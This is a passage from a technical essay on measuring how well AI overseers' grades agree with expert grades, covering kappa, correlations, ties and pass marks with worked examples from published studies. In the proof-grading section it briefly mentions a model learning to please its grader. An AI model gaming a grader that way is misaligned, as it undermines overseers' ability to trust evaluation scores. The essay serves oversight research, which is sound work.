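All these corrections assume that each output has one true grade, which experts miss through bias or noise, but sometimes there is no such grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the criteria have several valid readings, so a careful grader could consider more than one rating correct. Graders are usually told to pick a single rating, which hides any others they would consider correct.

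An even split among experts on whether to pass or fail a report is ambiguous in the same way as a tie in a direct comparison. The experts may all think either verdict is reasonable, or half may be sure that the report should pass and half that it should fail. An overseer that passes the report contradicts none of the experts in the first case and half of them in the second.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask graders to select every rating they consider reasonable, and call this selection a response set. They tested nine language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge chosen for its agreement with single forced ratings sometimes performed 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that single ratings aren't enough to recover the response sets in tasks like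 the pass-or-fail example, even if graders make no mistakes.

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" for graders who think both verdicts are reasonable. In simulations for the earlier version, one rating per output with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population of graders on 30% of outputs.

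Experts can also agree and all be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on one AI model shows about another. Their historical example is the aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of those physicists would have agreed on a high grade for a report that assumed the aether existed.

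Adding graders doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose real quality contributes a variance of 3 to the grades, the shared bias contributes 1, and individual noise contributes 4. The experimenter can't separate the bias from quality, so one grader seems to have a reliability of 0.5 and ten seem to have 0.91. But a perfect overseer's correlation with the average of those ten would be only 0.83, instead of the 0.95 the formula predicts, and no number of graders could raise it above 0.87.

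Detecting a bias that all the experts share requires evidence from outside the panel. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on completed research projects whose results were published after the systems' training cutoff. An experimenter could use the same projects to check the experts, as long as the experts don't already know the results.

### Averaging, adjudication or the full distribution

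When experts disagree, the experimenter has to decide what to compare the overseer's score with. For example, three physics teachers might give a 7 to a pendulum answer that has the wrong constant, while two engineers give it a 2.

Averaging gives 5, a grade that none of the experts chose. An average is the best choice when the differences are mostly random, but here it hides a disagreement about what the answer is for. Correcting for severity would not help either. A Rasch model fitted only to answers like this one would estimate that engineers are harsh, although they might grade a short answer with the right formula more generously than the teachers would.

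In adjudication, the experts discuss the case or another expert decides it. If they learn that a clockmaker asked the question, they may settle on 2. Adjudication works well when someone has overlooked an error or the instructions were unclear. But the most confident expert may simply win the argument, and a single adjudicator can make the same errors as a single grader. The experimenter should keep the original grades, because the final ones don't show how much the experts disagreed.

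The third option is to keep the full distribution, which is 60% for a grade of 7 and 40% for a grade of 2. The overseer can then predict how the experts will split, or give one grade that the experimenter compares with each expert's. An overseer who says 5 is 2.4 points away from the experts on average, and one who says 7 is 2.0 points away. If the experimenter had compared them with the average grade of 5 instead, the first overseer would have had no error and the second would have been 2 points off.

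Estimating the full distribution of expert grades requires many more than five experts per output. If 60% of five experts give a particular grade, the standard error of that share is 22 percentage points, and with 30 experts it is still 9 points. Few experiments can get 30 experts to grade every output, but they can collect extra grades for a sample. Asking some experts to grade the same outputs again a few weeks later would also help separate errors from real disagreement. An expert who gives an output a 7 one time and a 2 the other is probably unsure or careless, but if they give it a 2 both times and can explain why, the reference should include their view.

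## Measuring agreement between overseer and expert grades

Even with the best expert grades the experimenter can get, there are many ways to measure how closely an overseer's grades match them. Overseers A and B from the opening example show how much the choice matters. On ten answers that the expert graded from 0 to 9, A graded every answer one point too high, while B's only error was to swap the 7 and the 9.

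| Statistic | A | B | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | **80%** | Identical grades |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.10 | **0.78** | Identical grades, beyond chance |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 1.0 | **0.4** | The right level |
| Pearson correlation | **1.00** | 0.95 | A straight-line relationship |
| Spearman correlation | **1.00** | 0.95 | The right order |
| Correctly ordered pairs | **45 of 45** | 42 of 45 | The right order |
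| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.94 | **0.95** | The right level and order, with large errors counting most |

A wins on every statistic that looks only at order or at a straight-line fit, and B wins on the rest.

### How each statistic works

Exact agreement is the share of outputs on which the two grades are identical. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the overseer handed out the same set of grades at random. B's expected agreement is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.10, so its kappa is 0.7/0.9. A never gives a 0 and the expert never gives a 10, so A's expected agreement is 0.09, and its kappa is slightly negative because it matched even less often than that. Both statistics treat a one-point error as no better than a nine-point error. That makes sense for categories without an order, such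 as types of flaw, but it wastes information about grades.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the overseer's grade and the expert's, ignoring direction. The average signed error is also worth reporting. It is +1 for overseer A and 0 for overseer B. If A is reliably one point too high, the experimenter can subtract the point, but B's errors have no such simple correction.

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets of grades divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 whenever the grades lie exactly on a rising straight line, so A's extra point makes no difference. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When no grades are tied, it is

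ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an output's two ranks. B has two outputs that are two places out, which gives 1 − 48/990, or 0.95. The Pearson and Spearman correlations differ when the order is right but the spacing is wrong. An overseer who squared all the expert's grades would have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of 0.96.

Ten outputs form 45 pairs, and B reverses the three pairs among the top three outputs. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share reversed, which gives 1.00 for A and 0.87 for B.

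Quadratic weighted kappa compares squared errors with the squared errors expected by chance:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The statistic is 1 − 1/17.5 for A and 1 − 0.8/16.5 for B. Squaring makes a two-point error count four times as much as a one-point error, so B's two errors add up to 8 and A's ten errors add up to 10. B scores higher by less than 0.01, so this statistic hardly distinguishes an overseer that makes ten one-point errors from one that makes two two-point errors.

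### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha answers a slightly different question: do graders differ less on the same output than grades picked at random from the whole pool would? It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between graders on the same output and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two grades in the pool. It can handle any number of graders and doesn't require each of them to grade every output. But it treats all graders as equals, so if an overseer and an expert disagree, alpha doesn't favour the expert.

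The experimenter also has to choose how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, alpha is 0.94 for A and 0.95 for B. If any two different grades count as complete disagreement, A's alpha falls to −0.05. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which measure the experimenter chose.

The intraclass correlation estimates the reliability of a single grader's marks. The consistency version ignores differences in graders' severity, and gives 1.00 for A and 0.95 for B. The absolute-agreement version counts those differences as error, and gives 0.95 for A and 0.96 for B. Testing whether an overseer could replace an expert on a panel requires the absolute-agreement version, unless the panel uses its grades only to rank outputs.

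### Ties

Experts often give several outputs the same grade, especially when most are good. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that 42% to 53% of the pairs of translations they examined had tied expert scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. To show why ties matter, they give an example in which an expert grades six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One grader gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which reverses one pair. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which separates the four outputs that the expert graded equally.

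| | One pair reversed | Four ties broken |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Correct minus reversed pairs, expert ties ignored | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Kendall's tau-b, the usual version of tau for data with ties, gives the graders about the same score. If the experimenter ignores pairs that the expert tied, the grader who invented six differences between tied outputs gets a perfect score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore propose pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the grader orders correctly or correctly calls equal.

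By this measure, an overseer who gives every output the same grade would still score 53% on data where 53% of pairs are tied. Deutsch and colleagues suggest also reporting precision and recall separately for tied and untied pairs, which would expose such an overseer.

Graders who use a fine scale are at a disadvantage, because an overseer who gives one report 71 and another 72 may not think the reports really differ. Deutsch and colleagues address this with tie calibration, which treats scores as tied if they differ by less than some threshold and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. In an oversight experiment, it would be safer to choose each overseer's threshold using outputs outside the test set, so that no overseer gains from a threshold fitted to the test.

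### Agreement within a task and across tasks

An overseer can agree well with an expert without being able to judge the work. Suppose a model gives three answers to each of three physics questions, one easy, one of medium difficulty and one hard. Three overseers grade them:

| Question | Expert | Overseer G | Overseer J | Overseer K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 8, 8 | 9, 8, 7 | 4, 5, 6 |
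| Medium | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Hard | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Pearson correlation, all nine answers | | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Pearson correlation within each question | | Undefined | −1.00 | 1.00 |

G may not have read the answers. Models do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so an overseer can reach a correlation of 0.95 by grading only on the question's difficulty. J reaches 0.80 even though it ranks the answers to every question in exactly the wrong order. K can't tell easy questions from hard ones, but it would pick the best answer to every question.

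If an overseer chooses between drafts, or supplies preferences between answers to the same prompt for training, only the correlation within each task matters. The correlation across tasks matters when someone has to decide which reports in a mixed pile need an expert's attention. A single pooled correlation doesn't show which of these uses the overseer's grades are good for.

As G illustrates, a within-task correlation is undefined when all the grades in a group are equal, and software often leaves that group out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can reward a grader for giving equal grades in hard cases. They rounded an automatic translation grader's scores into a few broad bands, which made the correlation undefined for many groups. The average correlation on the remaining groups rose substantially. Pairwise accuracy avoids the problem because it is always defined.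 Pooling the nine within-question pairs in the example gives G and J a score of 0 and K a score of 9.

### Agreement on near-perfect work

Kappa, alpha and the correlations, like reliability, depend on how much the outputs differ. *Taming Scylla* (Villmow, 2026) provides an extreme example. Villmow built a framework for comparing coding agent set-ups and tried it on a trivial task, writing a script that prints "Hello, World!". The agent did the task once in each of seven set-ups, and three Claude models judged each result on a scale from 0 to 1.

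All 21 scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, and any two judges differed on average by only 0.03 to 0.05. Yet Krippendorff's alpha was −0.117, which means the judges' scores for the same script differed slightly more than scores drawn at random from the pool. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from −0.35 to 0.71.

Alpha is so low because the scripts barely differed in quality. They all worked, and the judges were mainly deciding how much to deduct for leftover files. If judges who typically differ by 0.05 graded work with a standard deviation of 0.25, alpha would be about 0.98. Correlation can drop for the same reason among the best outputs in any test, even when the rest vary widely.

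Villmow expected poor agreement on such an easy task and warns that seven results are too few for reliable correlations. The report also claims that averaging the three judges' grades captures true quality, but it has no human grades to test this against, and Villmow thinks most of the perfect scores are mistaken. Experimenters in this position should use harder tasks. If they can't, mean absolute error and the spread of the grades are more informative than alpha.

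### Two agreement checks from 2026

*NOEVERA* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated graders with human graders. The paper tested NoeVera, a research assistant that helps engineers configure the servers that run language models. Two language models graded the assistant's responses, and a third grader settled large disagreements. Two researchers then independently graded a sample of 36 responses, half from NoeVera and half from a rival system.

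| Comparison | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher with the other | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.79 |
| Average judge score with average researcher score | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 |
| One judge with the other | Spearman correlation | 0.88 |

The judges are not as close to the researchers in quality as the first two rows suggest, because averaging two people's grades removes some of the noise. If the judges were as reliable as the researchers and made no systematic errors of their own, we would expect the two averages to agree at about 0.88, not 0.77. The 0.88 in the last row isn't comparable with either alpha, because the Spearman correlation ignores any difference in how harsh the judges are.

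The sample is also small. Guha Neogi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but if we treat the researchers' alpha of 0.79 as an ordinary correlation, its 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.89. They report alpha separately for three types of task, which leaves roughly a dozen responses for each. NoeVera scored much higher than its rival overall (0.80 against 0.62), so some of the agreement may come from recognising which system was better rather than from judging individual responses. Calculating alpha separately for each system would show how much of the agreement comes from this difference.

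Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report more about their uncertainty in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* Their benchmark, SCOPE, gives a language model the description of a new machine-learning method and asks it to plan the experiments. GPT-5.2 compares the plan with the experiments in the published paper and grades six parts of the plan from 0 to 5. To check these grades, a human expert used the same rubric to grade plans for 60 of the 300 tasks.

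Quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.73 for the choice of baselines to 0.80 for the ablation studies, which test a method with one component removed. The 95% intervals are wide (0.55 to 0.87 for baselines). Liu and colleagues also publish the full table of human grades against model grades for each part. Unlike kappa alone, these tables show that most disagreements were by a single point and that GPT-5.2 was slightly harsher than the expert on datasets and baselines.

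But Liu and colleagues got these values after repeatedly looking for systematic differences between GPT-5.2 and the human expert and revising the rubric and instructions until agreement was high enough. They don't report a check on new tasks, so agreement on the other 240 tasks is probably somewhat lower. The intervals don't account for this. They also conclude that GPT-5.2 is about as reliable as a second human grader, although no second human graded the sample.

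### Proof grading

Mathematical proofs are a good test case for graded scoring because a proof can be partly right and mathematicians have long experience marking such work. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each solution earns from 0 to 7 points. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs graded by human experts. The AI grader being tested sees only the problem and the proof, with no reference solution or marking guidelines, and puts the proof into one of four classes.

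| Class | Human grades it covers | Grade it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 7 |
| Almost | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Partial | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |

The gap between 1 and 6 reflects how mathematicians mark, giving nearly full marks to a proof with a small slip but very few for some useful observations. Accuracy is the share of proofs that the grader puts in the right class. For the mean absolute error, Luong and colleagues convert each class into the grade in the last column and measure how far it is from the human grade, as a percentage of the scale. A grader that put every proof in the right class would still have an error of 3.9%, because the conversion changes some grades. For example, a proof with a human grade of 4 belongs in the "almost" class, which is converted to 6.

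| Grader | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | **54.0%** | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | **18.4%** |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% |

As with overseers A and B, the best grader depends on the statistic. o3 chose the right class most often, but the IMO version of Deep Think came closer to the human grades on average, probably because more of its mistakes were between neighbouring classes like "correct" and "almost". Deep Think's average error was about 1.3 points out of 7. The classes are roughly equal in size, so a grader that called every proof "partial" would be right about 25% of the time, with an average error of about 3 points.

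These two graders differ in accuracy by 3.8 points. If the results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.2 points, so o3's lead could be luck. The 1,000 proofs also come from only 30 problems, so the results are less certain than 1,000 independent results would be. Stronger models have appeared since, but the design still suits an oversight experiment, with these graders as the unaided overseers.

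Luong and colleagues also built an automatic grader for a companion benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, and its results look far better than those on IMO-GradingBench. They compared its average grade for each of 14 models with the human average, and found Pearson correlations of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. They suggest that the results are better because this grader was given a reference solution and marking guidelines, and because averaging over 30 problems smooths out its mistakes on individual proofs.

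Averaging alone could account for most of a correlation like 0.93. Suppose a grader's errors on single proofs are independent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points out of 7. Over 30 problems, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 0.46 points. The models' human scores on the advanced problems ranged from 3% to 66%, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so even this very unreliable grader would have a correlation of about 0.93 with the human averages. The score of 66% is also far above the others, most of which are below 25%, and one outlier can raise a Pearson correlation a great deal. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, adding such a point brought the Pearson correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's tau was only 0.82.

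A correlation between model averages supports using the grader to rank models, but it is weak evidence that the grader can tell a good proof from a bad one, which an overseer has to do. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct proofs. They recommend using it alongside human checks.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) cites the 0.93 correlation for the same grader, but warns that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. The researchers therefore had experts, including IMO medallists, grade one full run from each of two Gemini models without knowing where the proofs came from. They report high consistency between the expert and automatic grades. They also suggest treating any gap between the two as a possible sign that a system has learnt to please the grader. The 0.93 correlation can't rule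 this out for new systems because it was measured on older ones.

### Agreement between human graders

Researchers often use agreement between experts as the benchmark for an overseer. *IMProofBench* (2025) measured agreement between human graders on research-level proofs. Several people independently graded proofs for 43 questions, which produced 144 pairwise comparisons. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic and 68.9% on whether it showed mathematical insight.

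Like the agreement rates in GDPval, these raw percentages depend on how common each answer was. If graders found faulty logic in half the proofs, 66.7% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.33. If they found it in 80% of proofs, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be slightly negative. Either way, this level of agreement on logic is a low standard for an overseer to match.

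Matching a higher level of agreement wouldn't prove that an overseer is right either, because very different mistakes can produce the same level of agreement. Suppose two mathematicians grade 70 proofs and differ by one point on each, so their mean absolute difference is 1. An overseer matches one of the mathematicians on 60 proofs, but gives the full 7 points to ten confidently written but worthless proofs that deserve 0. Its mean absolute error is also 1. By this measure, the overseer is as good as a second expert, even though it can't be relied on to reject worthless proofs. Quadratic weighted kappa would distinguish the overseer from the second expert, as would a list of the largest errors.

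Sharing the experts' mistakes raises an overseer's agreement with them, while noise in the experts' grades limits the agreement that even a perfect overseer can reach. An overseer that is better than the experts may therefore agree with them no more than they agree with each other. To find out whether it is better, the experimenter needs to use proofs whose flaws are known in advance or have the experts recheck the cases where the overseer disagreed with them.

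### Choosing a statistic

As with severity weights, the experimenter should choose the main statistic before seeing any results, based on how the overseer's grades will be used. It usually makes sense to report one measure of level and one of order, since neither can replace the other. The last column of the table lists what a reader needs to interpret each result.

| Question | Statistic | Report with it |
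|---|---|---|
| Does the overseer choose the same category as the expert? | Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa | How often each category occurs |
| How far off are the overseer's grades? | Mean absolute error | Average signed error, and the error from always giving the same grade |
| Are large errors rare? | Quadratic weighted kappa | The full table of overseer grades against expert grades |
| Can the overseer rank a mixed set of outputs? | Spearman correlation, or pairwise accuracy with ties | The share of tied pairs |
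| Can the overseer pick the better answer to the same task? | Pairwise accuracy within tasks | The number of tasks as well as the number of pairs |
| Do several graders agree when some grades are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha | The measure of disagreement and the spread of grades |
| Could the overseer replace an expert on a panel? | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement | The same figure for two experts |
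| Can the overseer rank AI models? | Spearman correlation of the models' average grades | The number of models and the typical error on one output |

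## Turning graded scores into pass or fail

Many decisions that depend on an overseer's grades have only two outcomes. A maintainer merges a program or sends it back, and a company publishes a report or doesn't. Experimenters therefore often choose a pass mark, turn the expert's and the overseer's grades into pass or fail, and measure how often the two verdicts match. This gives an ordinary accuracy score, which is easy to read and to compare with results from older sandwiching and debate experiments.

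But which overseer scores better can depend on the pass mark. In the opening example, overseer A gave every answer one point too many, while overseer B only swapped the 7 and the 9.

| Pass mark | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 of 10 | **10 of 10** |
| 8 | **9 of 10** | 8 of 10 |

With a pass mark of 5, A wrongly passes the answer that the expert graded 4, and B makes no mistakes. With a pass mark of 8, both wrongly pass the answer graded 7, and B also wrongly fails the answer graded 9. B wins at every pass mark from 1 to 7, and A wins at 8 and 9, so an experimenter who set the pass mark after seeing the grades could choose the winner.

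Medical researchers have the same problem when they split patients into two groups by a measurement. In an example from *Dichotomization*, the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in the two groups, ranges from 1.1 to 1.9 depending on the body mass index used as the cutoff. Altman and Royston (2006) warn in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* against trying several cutoffs and keeping the most convincing result, because this exaggerates the difference between the groups.

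### What a cut discards

With a pass mark of 5, an output graded 5 counts the same as one graded 10. According to Altman and Royston, splitting a measurement at its median reduces statistical power as much as discarding a third of the data.

The loss is easy to derive if grades follow a normal distribution. Suppose a protocol raises every grade by a small amount *d*, measured in standard deviations. The average grade rises by *d*, and its standard error over *n* outputs is 1/√*n*. The pass rate *p* rises by about φ(*z*)*d*, where *z* is the position of the pass mark on the standard normal curve and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. The standard error of the pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing each rise by its standard error, squaring the results and taking their ratio gives

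fraction of information kept = φ(*z*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

| Pass rate | Information kept | Outputs needed to match 100 graded ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 75% | 54% | 186 |
| 90% | 34% | 292 |
| 95% | 22% | 447 |

The loss grows as the pass rate moves away from 50%, because fewer outputs score close enough to the pass mark for a small improvement to change their result. The table is symmetrical, so a test that 10% of outputs pass keeps 34%, the same as a test that 90% pass.

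An experiment that scores verdicts usually converts both the expert's grades and the overseer's to pass or fail. In 1983, the psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated that splitting one of two correlated variables into two groups at the mean reduces the variance that one explains in the other to about 64% of its original value, and splitting both reduces it to about 40%. In typical conditions, splitting both reduces statistical power as much as discarding 60% of the cases.

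Most of this loss comes from having only two categories. By the same calculation, five equally common grades keep about 90% of the information. The simulations in *Loss of power by degree of heaping in covariables* also show that statistical power falls as a scale becomes coarser and is lowest with two categories.

These figures assume that the grades are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, at least after a transformation such as taking logarithms. If outputs fall into two distinct clusters, such as programs that work and programs that crash, a cutoff between the clusters loses much less information.

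Pass rates can also differ when average grades are equal, as a commenter points out in the discussion of *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a blog post on turning graded scores into pass or fail. Suppose two teams write reports with an average grade of 6, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first team and 2 for the second. With a pass mark of 5, the first team passes 84% of the time and the second 69%. With a pass mark of 7, the first passes 16% of the time and the second 31%. A client who can only use reports graded 7 or higher should hire the second team, but the pass rate at either mark doesn't show that the teams' average grades are equal.

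*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, stresses that statistical analysis doesn't require categories, even though decisions do. In an oversight experiment, experts can likewise give graded scores, and the experimenter can apply the pass mark afterwards. The main comparison can then use a statistical model fitted to all the graded scores, with the pass rate reported alongside.

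### Noisy grades near the pass mark

Small errors in an expert's grades matter most when an output is close to the pass mark. Suppose these errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows how often the expert puts an output on the correct side of the mark.

| Distance of true quality from the pass mark | One expert | Average of four experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 69% | 84% |
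| 1 point | 84% | 98% |
| 2 points | 98% | Almost 100% |

These errors limit even a perfect overseer's accuracy, just as they limit its correlation with the expert. If quality and errors are normally distributed and the pass mark is at the median, such an overseer will agree with the expert on a fraction

1/2 + arcsin(√*r*)/π

of outputs, where *r* is the reliability of the expert's grades. This is 75% for a reliability of 0.5, 85% for 0.8 and 90% for 0.9.

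One remedy is to set an undecided band around the pass mark and leave out the outputs that fall inside it. In the example with a pass mark of 8, if the answers that the expert graded 7 and 8 are left out, A scores 8 out of 8 and B scores 7 out of 8. B's remaining error is that it failed the expert's favourite answer, which is a much clearer mistake than misjudging a borderline one. But a band removes the hardest cases, so the experimenter should report how many outputs fall inside it and how the overseers did on them.

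The overseer can also mark an output as undecided and refer it to an expert. The experimenter then needs to compare overseers at the same referral rate, because an overseer who refers half the outputs can easily be accurate on the rest.

Another remedy is to give the overseer a separate pass mark. Overseer A makes no mistakes if its pass mark is 6 when the expert's is 5, or 9 when the expert's is 8. With the expert's mark at 8, the best mark for overseer B is 7, which still leaves one error. This adjustment is fair if whoever uses the overseer can also make it. If the overseer will apply a fixed mark of 5 in practice, the test should use 5 too, because A would let substandard work through at that mark.

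### How testing bodies set a pass mark

Organisations that license doctors or certify professionals have to defend their pass marks to the people who fail. They commonly use one of two methods, and both would also work for AI outputs.

In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a candidate who is barely good enough to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. The expert's pass mark is the sum of these chances, each multiplied by the points for that question. The official pass mark is the average of the experts' pass marks.

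An expert could apply this method to the pendulum rubric by imagining an answer that is barely good enough:

| Criterion | Points | Chance of being met | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right equation of motion | +2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Step-by-step solution | +2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Correct formula | +5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Small-swing caveat | +1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| False claim about mass | −2 | 10% | −0.2 |
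| Total | | | 6.8 |

This expert's pass mark is 6.8 out of 10, so the worked answer and the short answer, with 4 points each, would both fail. People find such probabilities hard to estimate, so many panels discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did and then revise them.

Borderline methods set the pass mark using actual performances. Examiners score each performance in detail and also give an overall verdict of fail, borderline or pass. In the borderline-group version, the pass mark is the average or median score of the performances they called borderline. If there are only a few of these, the examiners can instead fit a line through all the scores and verdicts and use the score that corresponds to "borderline".

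The borderline method probably suits oversight experiments better, because experts have to read the outputs anyway and only need to add one verdict. It also provides a separate pass mark for the overseer, which is the average grade the overseer gives to the outputs the experts called borderline. With either method, the experts need to know what the work is for.

### Two pass marks for the same code

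In software, for example, two reasonable pass marks give very different results. One is whether a program passes its tests, and the other is whether the project's maintainers would accept it.

*Research Update* (2025), from the AI-evaluation organisation METR, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its success rate was 38% according to tests written by the original programmers. Researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged none fit to merge as it stood. Even the four that had passed the programmers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

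They also estimated how long a person would need to fix each submission, which is a graded measure of quality. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for those that passed the tests. The original tasks took a person 1.3 hours on average, so a submission that passed saved much of the work. Neither "38%" nor "none" reflects that saving. These estimates are rough, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

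METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger comparison with maintainers, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues that scores each fix by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged.

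Of those human fixes, the maintainers accepted only 68% but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Many of the rejected fixes were therefore close to being accepted, and a small difference in a maintainer's standards or mood could change the decision.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before it. For the same fixes and reviews, the unadjusted gap fell to 24 points when METR counted a fix as good enough if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way there.

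The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good fixes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad fixes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the fixes were good, rather than 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 fixes. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

The gap also ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another. Two of the three projects had a single reviewer, so the data can't show whether the projects or the reviewers differed in strictness.

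A single pass rate hid some of the models' progress. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected fixes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim that models are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. All five models are also now old.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers often write tests to check a specific change, so a different but valid solution may fail. But when maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, in a small check by METR, they found a valid fix for only 1 of 27 issues.

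### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Once an experimenter has chosen a pass mark, accuracy still depends on how many outputs pass. Two separate rates avoid this:

sensitivity = bad outputs that the overseer fails / all bad outputs

specificity = good outputs that the overseer passes / all good outputs

Here, "good" and "bad" mean that the expert passed or failed the output. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. An overseer that passes everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, however many outputs are good. An overseer that guesses at random also scores 0.5 on average.

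*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose a judge for comparing AI models. In one of its examples, two judges check 1,000 responses for policy violations, and 83 of the responses contain one.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | **63 of 83** | 47 of 83 |
| False alarms | 133 of 917 | **69 of 917** |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | **0.90** |
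| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | **0.71** |
| Balanced accuracy | **0.81** | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues consider the first judge better because it preserves more of the difference between models. If one model commits violations 10 percentage points more often than another, the judge will on average report a difference of

10 × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

points, which is 6.1 for the first judge and 4.9 for the second. The term in brackets is known as Youden's J. It always ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy, because it is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

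For other purposes, the second judge may be the better choice. The first catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy weights a missed violation about 11 times as heavily as a false alarm, because there are 11 times as many harmless responses as violations. In Collot and colleagues' simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy.

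All of these measures need a single pass mark for the overseer. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead covers every possible mark, plotting the share of bad outputs the overseer would catch at each one against the share of good outputs it would wrongly fail. The area under the curve equals the chance that the overseer grades a randomly chosen good output higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half.

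| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, pass mark 5 | 0.90 | **1.00** |
| Area under the curve, pass mark 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, pass mark 8 | **0.94** | 0.69 |
| Area under the curve, pass mark 8 | **1.00** | 0.88 |

A's area is 1.00 both times because the area, like a correlation, does not change with A's extra point. The expert's grades still need a pass mark, so B's area changes when that mark moves. The area also gives weight to pass marks on the overseer's scores that nobody would use, such as one that fails almost every good output.

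If the experimenter wants a single pass mark for the overseer, Collot and colleagues suggest choosing the one that gives the highest Youden's J on a separate set of labelled outputs.

### Debate with weak judges

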